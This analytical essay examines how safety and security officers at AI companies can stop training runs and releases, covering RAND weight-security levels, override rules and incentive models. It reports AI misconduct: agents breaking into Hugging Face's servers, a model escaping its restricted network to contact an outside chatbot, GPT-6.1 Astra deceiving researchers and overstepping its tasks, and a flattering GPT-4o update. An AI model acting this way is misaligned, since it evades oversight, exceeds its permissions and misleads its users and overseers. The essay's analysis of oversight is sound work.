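Staff can also use their leverage in favour of caution. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks new recruits to mention this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's appeal, so his account deserves some skepticism. Still, a researcher whom every company wants could make a strong safety officer a condition of taking the job.

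### Launches that went ahead

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve major releases, had not reviewed the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, described the episode to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed it, but described the test as small.

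According to the journalist Keach Hagey, an OpenAI director heard about the test from an employee, after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The joint board formally had a veto, but Microsoft could start a test without telling it. Ian Kennedy and Gary Splitter exposed the same weakness in university biosafety, where a committee could refuse only the experiments it knew about.

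OpenAI's safety staff knew about GPT-4o before its launch on 13 May 2024 but had little time to test it. Employees told the *Washington Post* that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and had planned a launch party before anyone knew the results. One said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

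The tests found no danger that would have barred the release under OpenAI's rules, so nobody can say that the company overrode a refusal. But the deadline made a refusal less likely. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, the time pressure favoured whoever wanted to go ahead, because a team with a week to finish its tests has less chance of finding a reason to object.

In April 2025 a few of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the behaviour of a planned GPT-4o update "felt" slightly off. The automated tests looked good, however, and a small group of users preferred the new version in trials. OpenAI released the update on 25 April. It flattered people excessively, agreeing with their doubts and encouraging their anger and impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

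OpenAI admitted that releasing the update was the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and to block launches based on testers' impressions even when the numbers looked good. That would help people in the position of Thiokol's engineers, who had serious doubts before the Challenger launch but could not quantify the danger. The testers still have no vote, though, and someone more senior decides whether their impressions are strong enough to delay a product.

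### Google refuses two of its stars

The clearest case of an AI company saying no to star scientists comes from Google. Noam Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By 2020 he and Daniel De Freitas had helped build a chatbot that could talk about almost any subject, and they wanted the public to try it. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, executives turned them down more than once because the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness.

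Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked the two men to stay, but they left in 2021 and founded a rival, Character.AI. Google maintained its refusal after they left and did not offer the public a general chatbot until March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

It is unclear how much safety influenced Google's decision to wait. Executives also had commercial reasons, since a chatbot that made things up could have embarrassed the company and hurt its search business. They made the decision themselves, and no account credits a particular safety officer with it.

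In 2024 Google agreed to a deal worth about $2.7 billion that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer and De Freitas back, and Shazeer became one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models. By then Character.AI had released the kind of product that Google had refused to release. Several families sued, alleging that its chatbots had harmed their children, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. Google had stopped the work on its own premises, but the scientists did it elsewhere, as Martin Cline had done with his gene experiment.

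An executive at another AI company could draw opposite lessons from this. Google survived the loss of two stars, but it fell behind a competitor and spent billions to repair the damage. An executive who remembers only the harm to Google will be reluctant to back a safety officer against a star scientist like Shazeer.

### A security memo and a dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He was a researcher, not a security officer, and had no power to stop anything. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling the company's protection against theft by foreign governments "egregiously insufficient". After a security incident, he also sent the memo to some board members. He says this annoyed OpenAI's leaders and that HR gave him a formal warning.

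OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. It dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time, both over alleged leaks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). Aschenbrenner says that he had shared a document about safety planning with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice. He also says OpenAI told him that the security memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to the dismissal and disputed many of his other claims.

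That July, the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models, so the break-in supports Aschenbrenner's general worry but doesn't prove that the weights were easy to steal. Neither he nor OpenAI has published enough to settle why he lost his job. He later started an investment fund that specializes in AI.

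### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

In a similar dispute in October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The *Wall Street Journal* described them as safety researchers accused of giving confidential material to an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct in how they handled sensitive information.

The three published an open letter on 8 October. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, lists the addressees as the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The first can halt a release, and the second advises the chief executive on dangerous models. The researchers were therefore writing to the people who most needed candid information from staff like them, and they said the firings had made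 former colleagues "afraid to speak".

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said the company told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI itself had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

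OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called the conduct a significant breach of trust but did not publish the evidence or say what information had left the company.

OpenAI's position is defensible in principle, because safety researchers see a company's most sensitive work and exempting them from security rules would leave an obvious gap. But a company can also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext to remove someone troublesome, and outsiders cannot check which explanation is right. Two years apart, Aschenbrenner and Balesni described nearly the same conduct, sharing an edited document with outside experts, and OpenAI treated it as a breach both times. If that is the rule, staff now have good reason to avoid such exchanges unless someone senior approves them in writing.

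California's whistleblower law might not have helped the three researchers, because it does not cover reports to an outside evaluator. As far as is known, none of them tried to halt a particular model, so their case is evidence about whether problems reach the people in charge, not about what happens to an officer who orders a stop.

### Can safety staff stop work by resigning?

Resignations from AI companies have had no effect comparable to the engineers' departures from Los Alamos. Those departures helped close the lab's plutonium building, because nobody could lawfully run certain operations without the engineers' evaluations.

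Jan Leike, who helped lead the superalignment team, left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and neither company paused its work.

Kokotajlo had left the previous month because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists publicized it. David Robinson, who worked on policy at OpenAI, later resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic*.

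In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he thought the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly, according to AP's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Amodei defends the company's approach in his November essay. He believes that AI can be built safely, that the risks depend on how companies build it, and that a careful company in the lead can move the others towards better practice. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

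An AI company doesn't need a licensed safety engineer to approve a training run, so it can keep training after its safety staff leave. A resignation can still embarrass the company or make recruitment harder, but it also removes someone who might have objected to the next model.

### OpenAI halts its own work

The stops in 2026 were larger than any that AI companies had announced before. Some of the work in the table is reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. Pretraining is the earlier and usually longer stage, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.

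| What stopped | What prompted it | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer | The attack on Hugging Face | The company | Two weeks, but longer for its largest planned run |
| One OpenAI research run, 20 September | A model escaping its restricted network | An unnamed person | For good |
| OpenAI's training and tests of its most capable models, late September | The same escape | The company | Until it had checked its fixes |
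| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Poor results in alignment tests | The company | For good |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, November | A decision to require better security and alignment | The company | At least six weeks |
| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models, by November | Weak filters against misuse | The company | Until the filters improve |

Accounts of the first stop differ slightly. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates it to July, while *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) describes a two-week pause announced in August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was moving resources to safety. OpenAI may have stopped some work in July and announced a broader pause later.

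The September pause covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools, which let a model act on other computers. TechSpot reports that the model that escaped will never resume training, and that OpenAI planned a new run with better alignment. The company also warned that it expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to Condon.

Each stop followed an embarrassing failure. Hours before it announced the September pause, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, and lawmakers were already pressing the companies to slow down. These stops resemble those at the CDC in 2014, when the director closed laboratories after accidents. They show that a chief executive can halt valuable work once the danger is public, but a safety officer who wants to act before an accident has a harder case to make.

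### Who cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September is better evidence that safety staff can make a difference, because the company's own tests found the problem before the public had the model. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in testing the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

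Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision, so her staff probably supplied the evidence and may have recommended the cancellation. OpenAI has not disclosed whether she had a veto, whether anyone argued for the launch, or whether Altman made the final decision.

Jain had become interim head of safety systems that summer. Her predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, left in July during a reorganization, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a report in *Wired*. Jain and the other safety teams now reported to Mia Glaese, a vice-president in charge of both research and safety.

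Jain's superior is also responsible for research, which people who favour independent officers would expect to weaken her. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that the arrangement would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Two months later the company cancelled a major release on safety grounds. This suggests that a safety team inside a research division is not always powerless, though one case cannot prove Chen right. Naval Reactors works on a similar principle, but its director has far more job security.

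The cancellation was expensive for OpenAI. It came a day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). Jackson predicted that some people would dismiss the announcement as a way to excite investors and the public, but he doubts that explanation, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

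He also argues that a private company should not make such decisions, since it gains from having the best model and its rivals may not be as careful. Jackson wants governments to assess models before release. An outside regulator could also strengthen people like Jain, who would no longer have to persuade colleagues to give up revenue voluntarily.

OpenAI kept the underlying work and planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base while it tried to correct the faults. Researchers will usually find that easier to accept than losing a whole project, which may be one reason the decision held.

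### Anthropic delays training for the sake of security

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the pretraining of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The delay was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and "the security guarding its model weights". Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

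This is the closest any AI company has publicly come to stopping research because its security was not good enough. Amodei wrote that "we" had decided on the delay, and did not mention the security chief or the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose approval Anthropic's policy requires for some decisions. The security team may have asked for the delay, or Amodei may have thought of it himself.

News reports sometimes combined the training delay with a separate decision about releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. It also quotes Amodei on the release pause, which has no fixed length. Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It had also limited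 its employees' use of one model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Such a limit affects star researchers directly because they lose some access to the company's best tool.

Amodei's critics doubted that the six-week training delay would achieve much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the effect is small because Anthropic was not stopping its other research and development. The estimate comes from the group's model of AI progress, which Lifland thinks slightly understates the effect in this case. The group also wants a much longer pause, so it was unlikely to be impressed by this one.

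Lifland expected a larger effect from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors. He estimated that keeping to this rule as AI research accelerated would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait is shorter than the training delay, but it would apply to each new model and affect the research itself.

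But two or three days is a poor measure of whether the security work succeeded. Six weeks may be enough to close an important gap in how Anthropic stores its weights, even if its competitors and its own researchers advance at nearly the same speed. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the work succeeded, because publishing the details of a company's defences would help thieves.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had reached a natural break between training runs and was presenting it as restraint. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public false claim. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to an employee's, which could make a false claim harder to keep up.

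*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, less than two weeks after they began trading. New shares often move sharply, and one day's rise can't show that investors liked the pause. But an executive will now find it harder to tell a safety officer that any delay will ruin the share price.

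Ortutay adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. That decision will be more revealing than the first, because researchers will have waited six weeks and competitors may have moved ahead, so there will be less patience for anyone who asks for more time to finish the security work.

### What security staff have done

Security staff at AI companies restrict what researchers can see. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI told only approved employees about some sensitive projects, kept its most valuable technology on isolated systems, and blocked those systems from connecting to the internet without approval. Such controls apply to famous researchers as well as new ones. No company has published how often its security staff refused a senior scientist's request for access, or how many of those refusals were later overturned.

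In January 2024 Google's security staff cut off the network access of Linwei Ding, a software engineer, and locked his laptop. He had been copying confidential files about Google's AI computing systems since 2022 while secretly working with companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Nobody at Google had a reason to overrule the security staff, because Ding was not a star and had already resigned. The staff had the authority they needed, but they learned of the theft more than a year after it began, too late to prevent it.

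A member of the security staff may have stopped OpenAI's run on 20 September. A research model had found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that someone acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's published account does not identify that person's job. It is also unclear whether the employee who acknowledged the alert had the authority to stop the run, or assumed the automatic system had already stopped it.

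## What would make an AI security team's veto credible?

The person who acknowledged OpenAI's alert on 20 September may not have known whether stopping the run was their decision. RAND, an American research organization, has described a company where a security team would know. Its report on protecting model weights, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, sets out five levels of security, each able to keep out more capable thieves than the last (RAND 2024). The fourth level should defeat most ordinary operations by leading state hackers. At that level, the security team has a veto "formally and in practice" over changes to networks, products and the work environment that may weaken security, even if the changes matter commercially.

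RAND offers these levels as benchmarks and does not claim that any company meets them. The veto is also one item in a very long list. A company could quickly put a veto in writing, but whether it holds in practice depends on what the officer and her superiors each stand to lose.

### A stop worth $44 million that nobody orders

Suppose, with invented figures, that a security officer finds a flaw in the system that stores an AI company's model weights, which are worth $5 billion. She estimates a 2 percent chance that someone will use the flaw to steal the weights in the coming week. Halting all work on the weights for a week would let her team fix the flaw and remove that risk, but it would cost $56 million in idle computers and staff.

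The expected loss from carrying on is 2 percent of $5 billion, or $100 million, so the halt saves the company $44 million on average. But the star researcher whose training run would stop can dispute the 2 percent, because nobody can estimate such a risk precisely enough to prove him wrong. The halt saves money on average only if the chance of theft is above 1.12 percent ($56 million divided by $5 billion). If he persuades the chief executive that the chance is 1 percent, the expected loss drops to $50 million and the halt seems to waste $6 million.

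The officer also has to consider her own position. Let *B* be what she gains if her superiors uphold her, and *R* what it costs her if they override her, which could include her influence, her next promotion or her job. If *p* is the chance that they uphold her, speaking up is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*R* to her. Silence is worth nothing, so she speaks only if

*p* > *R*/(*B* + *R*)

If *R* is nine times *B*, she needs more than a 90 percent chance of winning, but if the two are equal, 50 percent is enough. An officer with a 70 percent chance and a lot to lose will therefore say nothing, even though her order would be worth about $31 million to the company on average.

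Staying silent is also risky for her, because she may get the blame if thieves take the weights. But this risk hardly matters if the chance of theft is 2 percent. If the blame would hurt her as much as an override, and having objected would spare her from it, the chance of winning she needs falls only from 90 to about 88 percent.

A security officer has to find out about a problem before she can object to it. A company that wants to hear her objections can make her more likely to win or make losing less painful.

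### Early sight of plans

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that outsiders should be able to halt some AI work. They point out that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic from the company's agents in May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. They also want companies to record important decisions before acting on them. A release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, so the record would include earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Veto holders can't stop a plan nobody tells them about, as happened with Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, which the joint safety board never reviewed.

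Objecting early is also less disruptive. An officer who sees a plan in March can ask for a different storage system, but by June she would have to interrupt a run that already uses the planned one.

Researchers may still tell a security officer only what they want her to know. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, notes that risk staff may not realize they see only what the business chooses to show them. A security team has an advantage because it can get much of its information from computer systems. At RAND's third security level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, the company keeps its model weights in a few central places, prevents researchers from making extra copies, and logs every sensitive use.

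Someone then has to read the logs. RAND's benchmark for the third level is a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. A company with 2,000 employees would need a security team of 100.

### Limits agreed beforehand

Thiokol's engineers might have stopped the Challenger launch if someone had written a minimum temperature into the launch rules a month earlier. The AI company could likewise agree in advance to stop work on any system with a known route to the weights until someone closes that route. The officer would then have to show only that the route exists, and the researcher's doubts about the 2 percent would no longer matter.

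RAND's third level includes several requirements that a company could turn into limits of this kind, although RAND does not propose this. For example, production systems must receive critical security updates within seven days, and weights may exist only in approved places. An officer can check both without understanding the research. Losing the monitoring data should itself be a reason to stop, as it is on a rocket range.

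At least one company's safety framework has a strict rule: if the company cannot reach the necessary level of security, "further capabilities development of the model must be paused" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The framework scored 75 percent in that evaluation for its rules on when to proceed or stop, but zero for naming who is responsible for each risk. A board of four executives, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk, oversees the company's most advanced models. None of the four has the title of security chief.

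Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who decide whether a company has met its limits have strong incentives to conclude that its safeguards are adequate, because a pause would be extremely costly. Someone outside the research team should therefore do the measuring. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a company can define its triggers so narrowly that they never apply. It can also rewrite them, as Anthropic did when it replaced fixed lists of protections with broader arguments about risk.

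A list can also be too rigid. RAND warns that fixed requirements may draw attention away from an organization's particular weaknesses. The officer therefore needs some power to stop work over a danger that nobody foresaw, though in those cases she will have to persuade others that stopping is justified.

### A second key

When a rocket veers off course, the flight control officer can send the destruct signal without the launch team's cooperation. Security staff can similarly control something researchers need. At RAND's third security level, several people, including a senior executive such as the CISO, must approve each copy of a full set of weights. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Other sensitive actions must wait for a security review, which RAND accepts may cause a significant delay.

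If the officer has to order a halt, the researcher can keep working while they argue, but if his job needs her approval, it waits until the dispute is settled. A company could apply the same approval rule to computing power by having the software that assigns jobs to machines reject any very large run that security has not approved. Rosenbacke and colleagues include starting such runs in their short list of actions that a supervisor could stop.

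Delay can be useful in itself. At the fourth security level, RAND suggests waiting at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of any change to the code that controls access to the weights. The delay gives several people time to notice a malicious change, even if an attacker has taken over employees' computers and submits it overnight.

A security team's veto is useless if people can get around it. RAND requires that nobody be able to force a change through, and worries about administrators and lawyers with emergency access that bypasses the usual defences. Peiter Zatko could not lock down Twitter's live systems because too many engineers already had access.

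An officer who receives 200 requests a day will probably approve most of them without much thought. RAND would reduce the number of requests by limiting who can make them. At its third security level, no more than 100 people may run their own code on the weights with capped output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may copy them. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

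Companies should also practise stopping. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed on 20 September. A model exposed the fault, which a drill might have revealed earlier.

### Narrow stops with a way back

The officer can win more easily if she asks to halt less work. Suppose the flaw affects only a quarter of the company's work on the weights, and halting that quarter, at a cost of $14 million, removes the same risk. The table shows how much each halt would save or waste on average.

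| Chance of theft that week | Expected loss | Halt everything ($56 million) | Halt a quarter ($14 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 million | Saves $44 million | Saves $86 million |
| 1% | $50 million | Wastes $6 million | Saves $36 million |
| 0.5% | $25 million | Wastes $31 million | Saves $11 million |
| 0.1% | $5 million | Wastes $51 million | Wastes $9 million |

The researcher could defeat the full halt by arguing the estimated chance down to 1 percent, but to defeat the narrow halt he would have to argue it below 0.28 percent. However, an officer eager to seem reasonable may halt too little and leave another route open.

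The stand-down at Los Alamos began in a day but took up to ten months to end, and it turned many people against it. A stop order should therefore state what has to happen before work resumes. In the example, work might resume only after engineers close the flaw and a tester who did not write the fix tries to break in and fails. Both the officer and the head of research could sign the result.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would also keep emergency stops short and have an independent body decide whether to extend them. Each extra day of the full halt costs $8 million, so a time limit protects the company from an officer who keeps finding more to check. But the limit also gives the researcher a reason to stall until the order expires, so the independent body would have to meet before then.

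### Protection from dismissal

The director of Naval Reactors has an eight-year term and can refuse an admiral without fearing for his job. Zatko lost his job about two months after the chief executive who had hired him left. Job security lowers *R*, the ratio of what an officer loses if she is overridden to what she gains if she wins. If *R* falls from nine to two, the lowest chance of success at which she will speak up falls from 90 percent to 67 percent.

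A company could start by requiring a committee of outside directors to approve any decision to dismiss the security chief or cut her pay. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a more independent supervisor, who would not report to the chief executive, whom the company could not dismiss, and whose salary would come from a fund that all the participating companies paid into. They note that at NASA, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could endanger astronauts, because one kind of independence is not enough.

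This would be risky with an employee who knows how to reach the weights, because the company must be able to remove her quickly if she leaks secrets or abuses her access. But that power would also let the company remove her for an inconvenient objection by calling it misconduct. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe this happened to them. One solution is to let the company suspend her access immediately but have someone outside it decide whether she loses her job.

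Junior staff need protection too, since they often notice problems first. Rosenbacke and colleagues would tell the supervisor who challenged a decision but leave the names out of the public summary. Job security, however, does little to stop a manager from cutting an officer's staff or excluding her from meetings.

### A line to the board

Companies in many industries divide responsibility for risk using the three lines of defence model, which Schuett applies to AI. Research and product managers handle the risks of their own work. Risk and compliance staff advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check both groups' work and report to the board. The chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. If a security chief also reported to both, the chief executive could not keep a dispute from the board.

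But the model does not give the challengers a veto. Schuett counts a company's lawyers among the advisers only if they have no power to decide. A security team that can block work is making business decisions, so someone else has to check those decisions. In a 2015 survey, 75 percent of internal audit professionals said their organization followed the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Research on banks gives some support for taking a risk officer's case to the board, at least where directors meet often and understand the subject.

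In his later paper, Schuett recommends that AI companies set up internal audit departments. Most directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what the board wants to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. Auditors could attend the meetings where staff judge their own safeguards. They could also hear from an engineer whose boss has threatened to fire her for objecting to a release.

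Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that auditors examine who can override a safety decision and whether staff follow the procedure. A release without the required safety approvals could trigger a special review. But even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and the dispute in the example will be over in a week. The auditors might later establish that the chief executive broke the rules, but to win the dispute, the officer needs a director who will respond the same day.

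Companies may also struggle to find suitable auditors because, as Schuett acknowledges, few people know both AI and internal audit. Schuett also acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent.

### Overrides that somebody signs

In 2006, NASA's administrator launched a shuttle over two senior officials' written objections, and everyone knew the decision was his. An executive who has to sign for a risk will probably look harder at the evidence first, which improves the objecting officer's chance of winning the dispute.

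Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing a record of every override, with the executive's name and reasons. They also want each company to publish a map of who holds each power, who can override them, and which body must be told of an override. Reporting to an outside body matters because the executive may control the company's own files. The technical evidence would stay confidential, since a description of the flaw would help a thief. They admit that the map would also show outsiders whom to pressure.

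Signing off on risks can become routine, as NASA's waivers did before the Columbia disaster, so an override of the security team's veto should expire. If the chief executive accepts a risk for a week, he should have to sign again when the week ends, with the security officer's latest estimate of the risk in front of him.

Making executives answer for overrides can also make them too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people who face too much personal blame choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge the executive on whether he considered the evidence and answered the warning in writing, not on whether a theft followed. If the chance of theft really was 1 percent, refusing the full halt was the right decision even if someone stole the weights.

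### Outsiders who act on the record

The 2001 shutdown of research at Johns Hopkins gave other universities a reason to respect their review boards. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope businesses will also put pressure on AI companies. They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to require outside supervision before providing money, insurance or computing power. They argue that a hospital should prefer a supplier that can show who checked its model and who could have stopped it, because the hospital has to justify its decisions to patients.

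Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a precedent in banking. When the United States had no central bank, New York's banks policed one another through the clearing house where they settled payments. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house checked its condition, published the results, and could expel the bank if it failed. The members had an obvious reason to care, since one bank's collapse could start a run on the others. It is less clear that a hospital would give up the best available model because its maker had overridden a security officer. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that if customers don't ask for supervision, the first company to accept it will bear the burden and gain nothing. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they would benefit if customers asked for supervision.

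Ordinary insurance could make the company less willing to halt work. If an insurer covered $1 billion of the loss, the company would have only $4 billion at stake. The full halt would then be worth its cost only if the chance of theft was above 1.4 percent, instead of 1.12 percent. A policy that paid nothing if the chief executive had overridden the officer would remove this effect and give the chief executive a new reason to listen to the officer.

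Regulators may not act on what they learn either. Switzerland's financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### What if most warnings are false alarms?

A security officer who raises too many false alarms could cost the company more than theft would. If only one in four of her warnings concerns a real flaw, the average chance of theft per warning is 0.5 percent, and a full halt wastes $31 million each time. A full halt is worthwhile only if at least 56 percent of her warnings are real, but halting a quarter of the work is worthwhile if 14 percent are. An officer who is often wrong may therefore still be worth listening to, but she should have narrower powers.

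Companies can also protect officers too well. If an officer gained nine times as much when her superiors upheld a stop as she lost when they overruled it, she would order stops that had only a 10 percent chance of being upheld, and her superiors would soon no longer take her seriously. An overruled officer should face some penalty, but one much smaller than the loss of her career.

Tying officers' pay to the number of stops they order would encourage false alarms if more stops paid better, and silence if fewer did. Rosenbacke and colleagues think it is more useful to count how often a challenge changed a decision before a stop was needed.

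### Would researchers hide their work?

A researcher who expects a refusal may split one large run into several small ones or describe it as something harmless. Strict controls give people more reason to do this, and some would hinder valuable work. RAND acknowledges that many popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals need full access to the weights, which its third security level does not allow, so some of the people looking for a way around the rules would be safety researchers.

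Large runs are hard to conceal from a security team that controls the computers. For smaller work, it is better to give researchers a convenient way to follow the rules. RAND suggests, for example, a secure machine where approved researchers can run any code on the model weights but can each take out only one gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to remove a one-terabyte model, or about eight if a tenth of the data were enough. Several people could pool their allowances, so RAND would also cap the number of accounts.

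Officers who help researchers will also learn more about the research. The radiation staff who collected laboratories' waste learned things that inspectors never did. An AI security team that gets experiments running quickly on secure machines might hear about the next experiment before it starts.

### Would competitors pull ahead?

A company that pauses alone loses time to its rivals. This is a serious objection to long pauses, but it is weaker when the purpose is to protect the model's weights. A competitor that steals them gets the model without paying to train it, which hurts the company far more than falling a week behind. The objection is stronger if the flaw takes six months to fix, or if the officer is worried about what the model might do rather than who might steal it.

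Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest an agreement on binding stops to training and release that takes effect only once a set number of companies have signed. Until then, each company would publish its own limit and have to explain any breach. They accept that a company facing a costly stop could withdraw or move the work to another country, and they think lasting supervision will need legislation.

### Who checks the officer?

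An officer may come to think like the people she is supposed to restrain. Schuett reports the criticism that, under the three-lines model, risk staff who work close to profit-seekers can adopt their attitude to risk. A security chief who owns shares in the company also loses money when a launch is delayed. RAND's fourth security level includes vetting investors so that they cannot press the company to weaken its security. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms, declared interests and a waiting period before anyone moves between the supervisor's team and the company. They admit that a supervisor will always depend on the company for access and expertise, and aim mainly to make that dependence visible.

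The opposite danger is an officer who answers to nobody. She could hold up a rival's project out of spite, or delay everything because her career would suffer from a theft but not from a delay. If she could also approve copies of the weights by herself, she would be a major insider threat. RAND's requirement for several approvals should therefore apply to security staff too.

Most of the remedies are ordinary. The company can publish a short list of what the security team may stop, require written reasons, and give the researcher an appeal within days. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also review the supervisor's decisions not to act. Such a review would have caught Credit Suisse's risk officers as they approved repeated payments to Archegos.

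The chief executive's power to override a veto is another safeguard, provided he has to sign for it. A delayed training run can start again next week, so it makes sense to let him make the final decision on most stops. An absolute veto makes more sense for sending the model's weights outside the company's control, because nobody can take them back.
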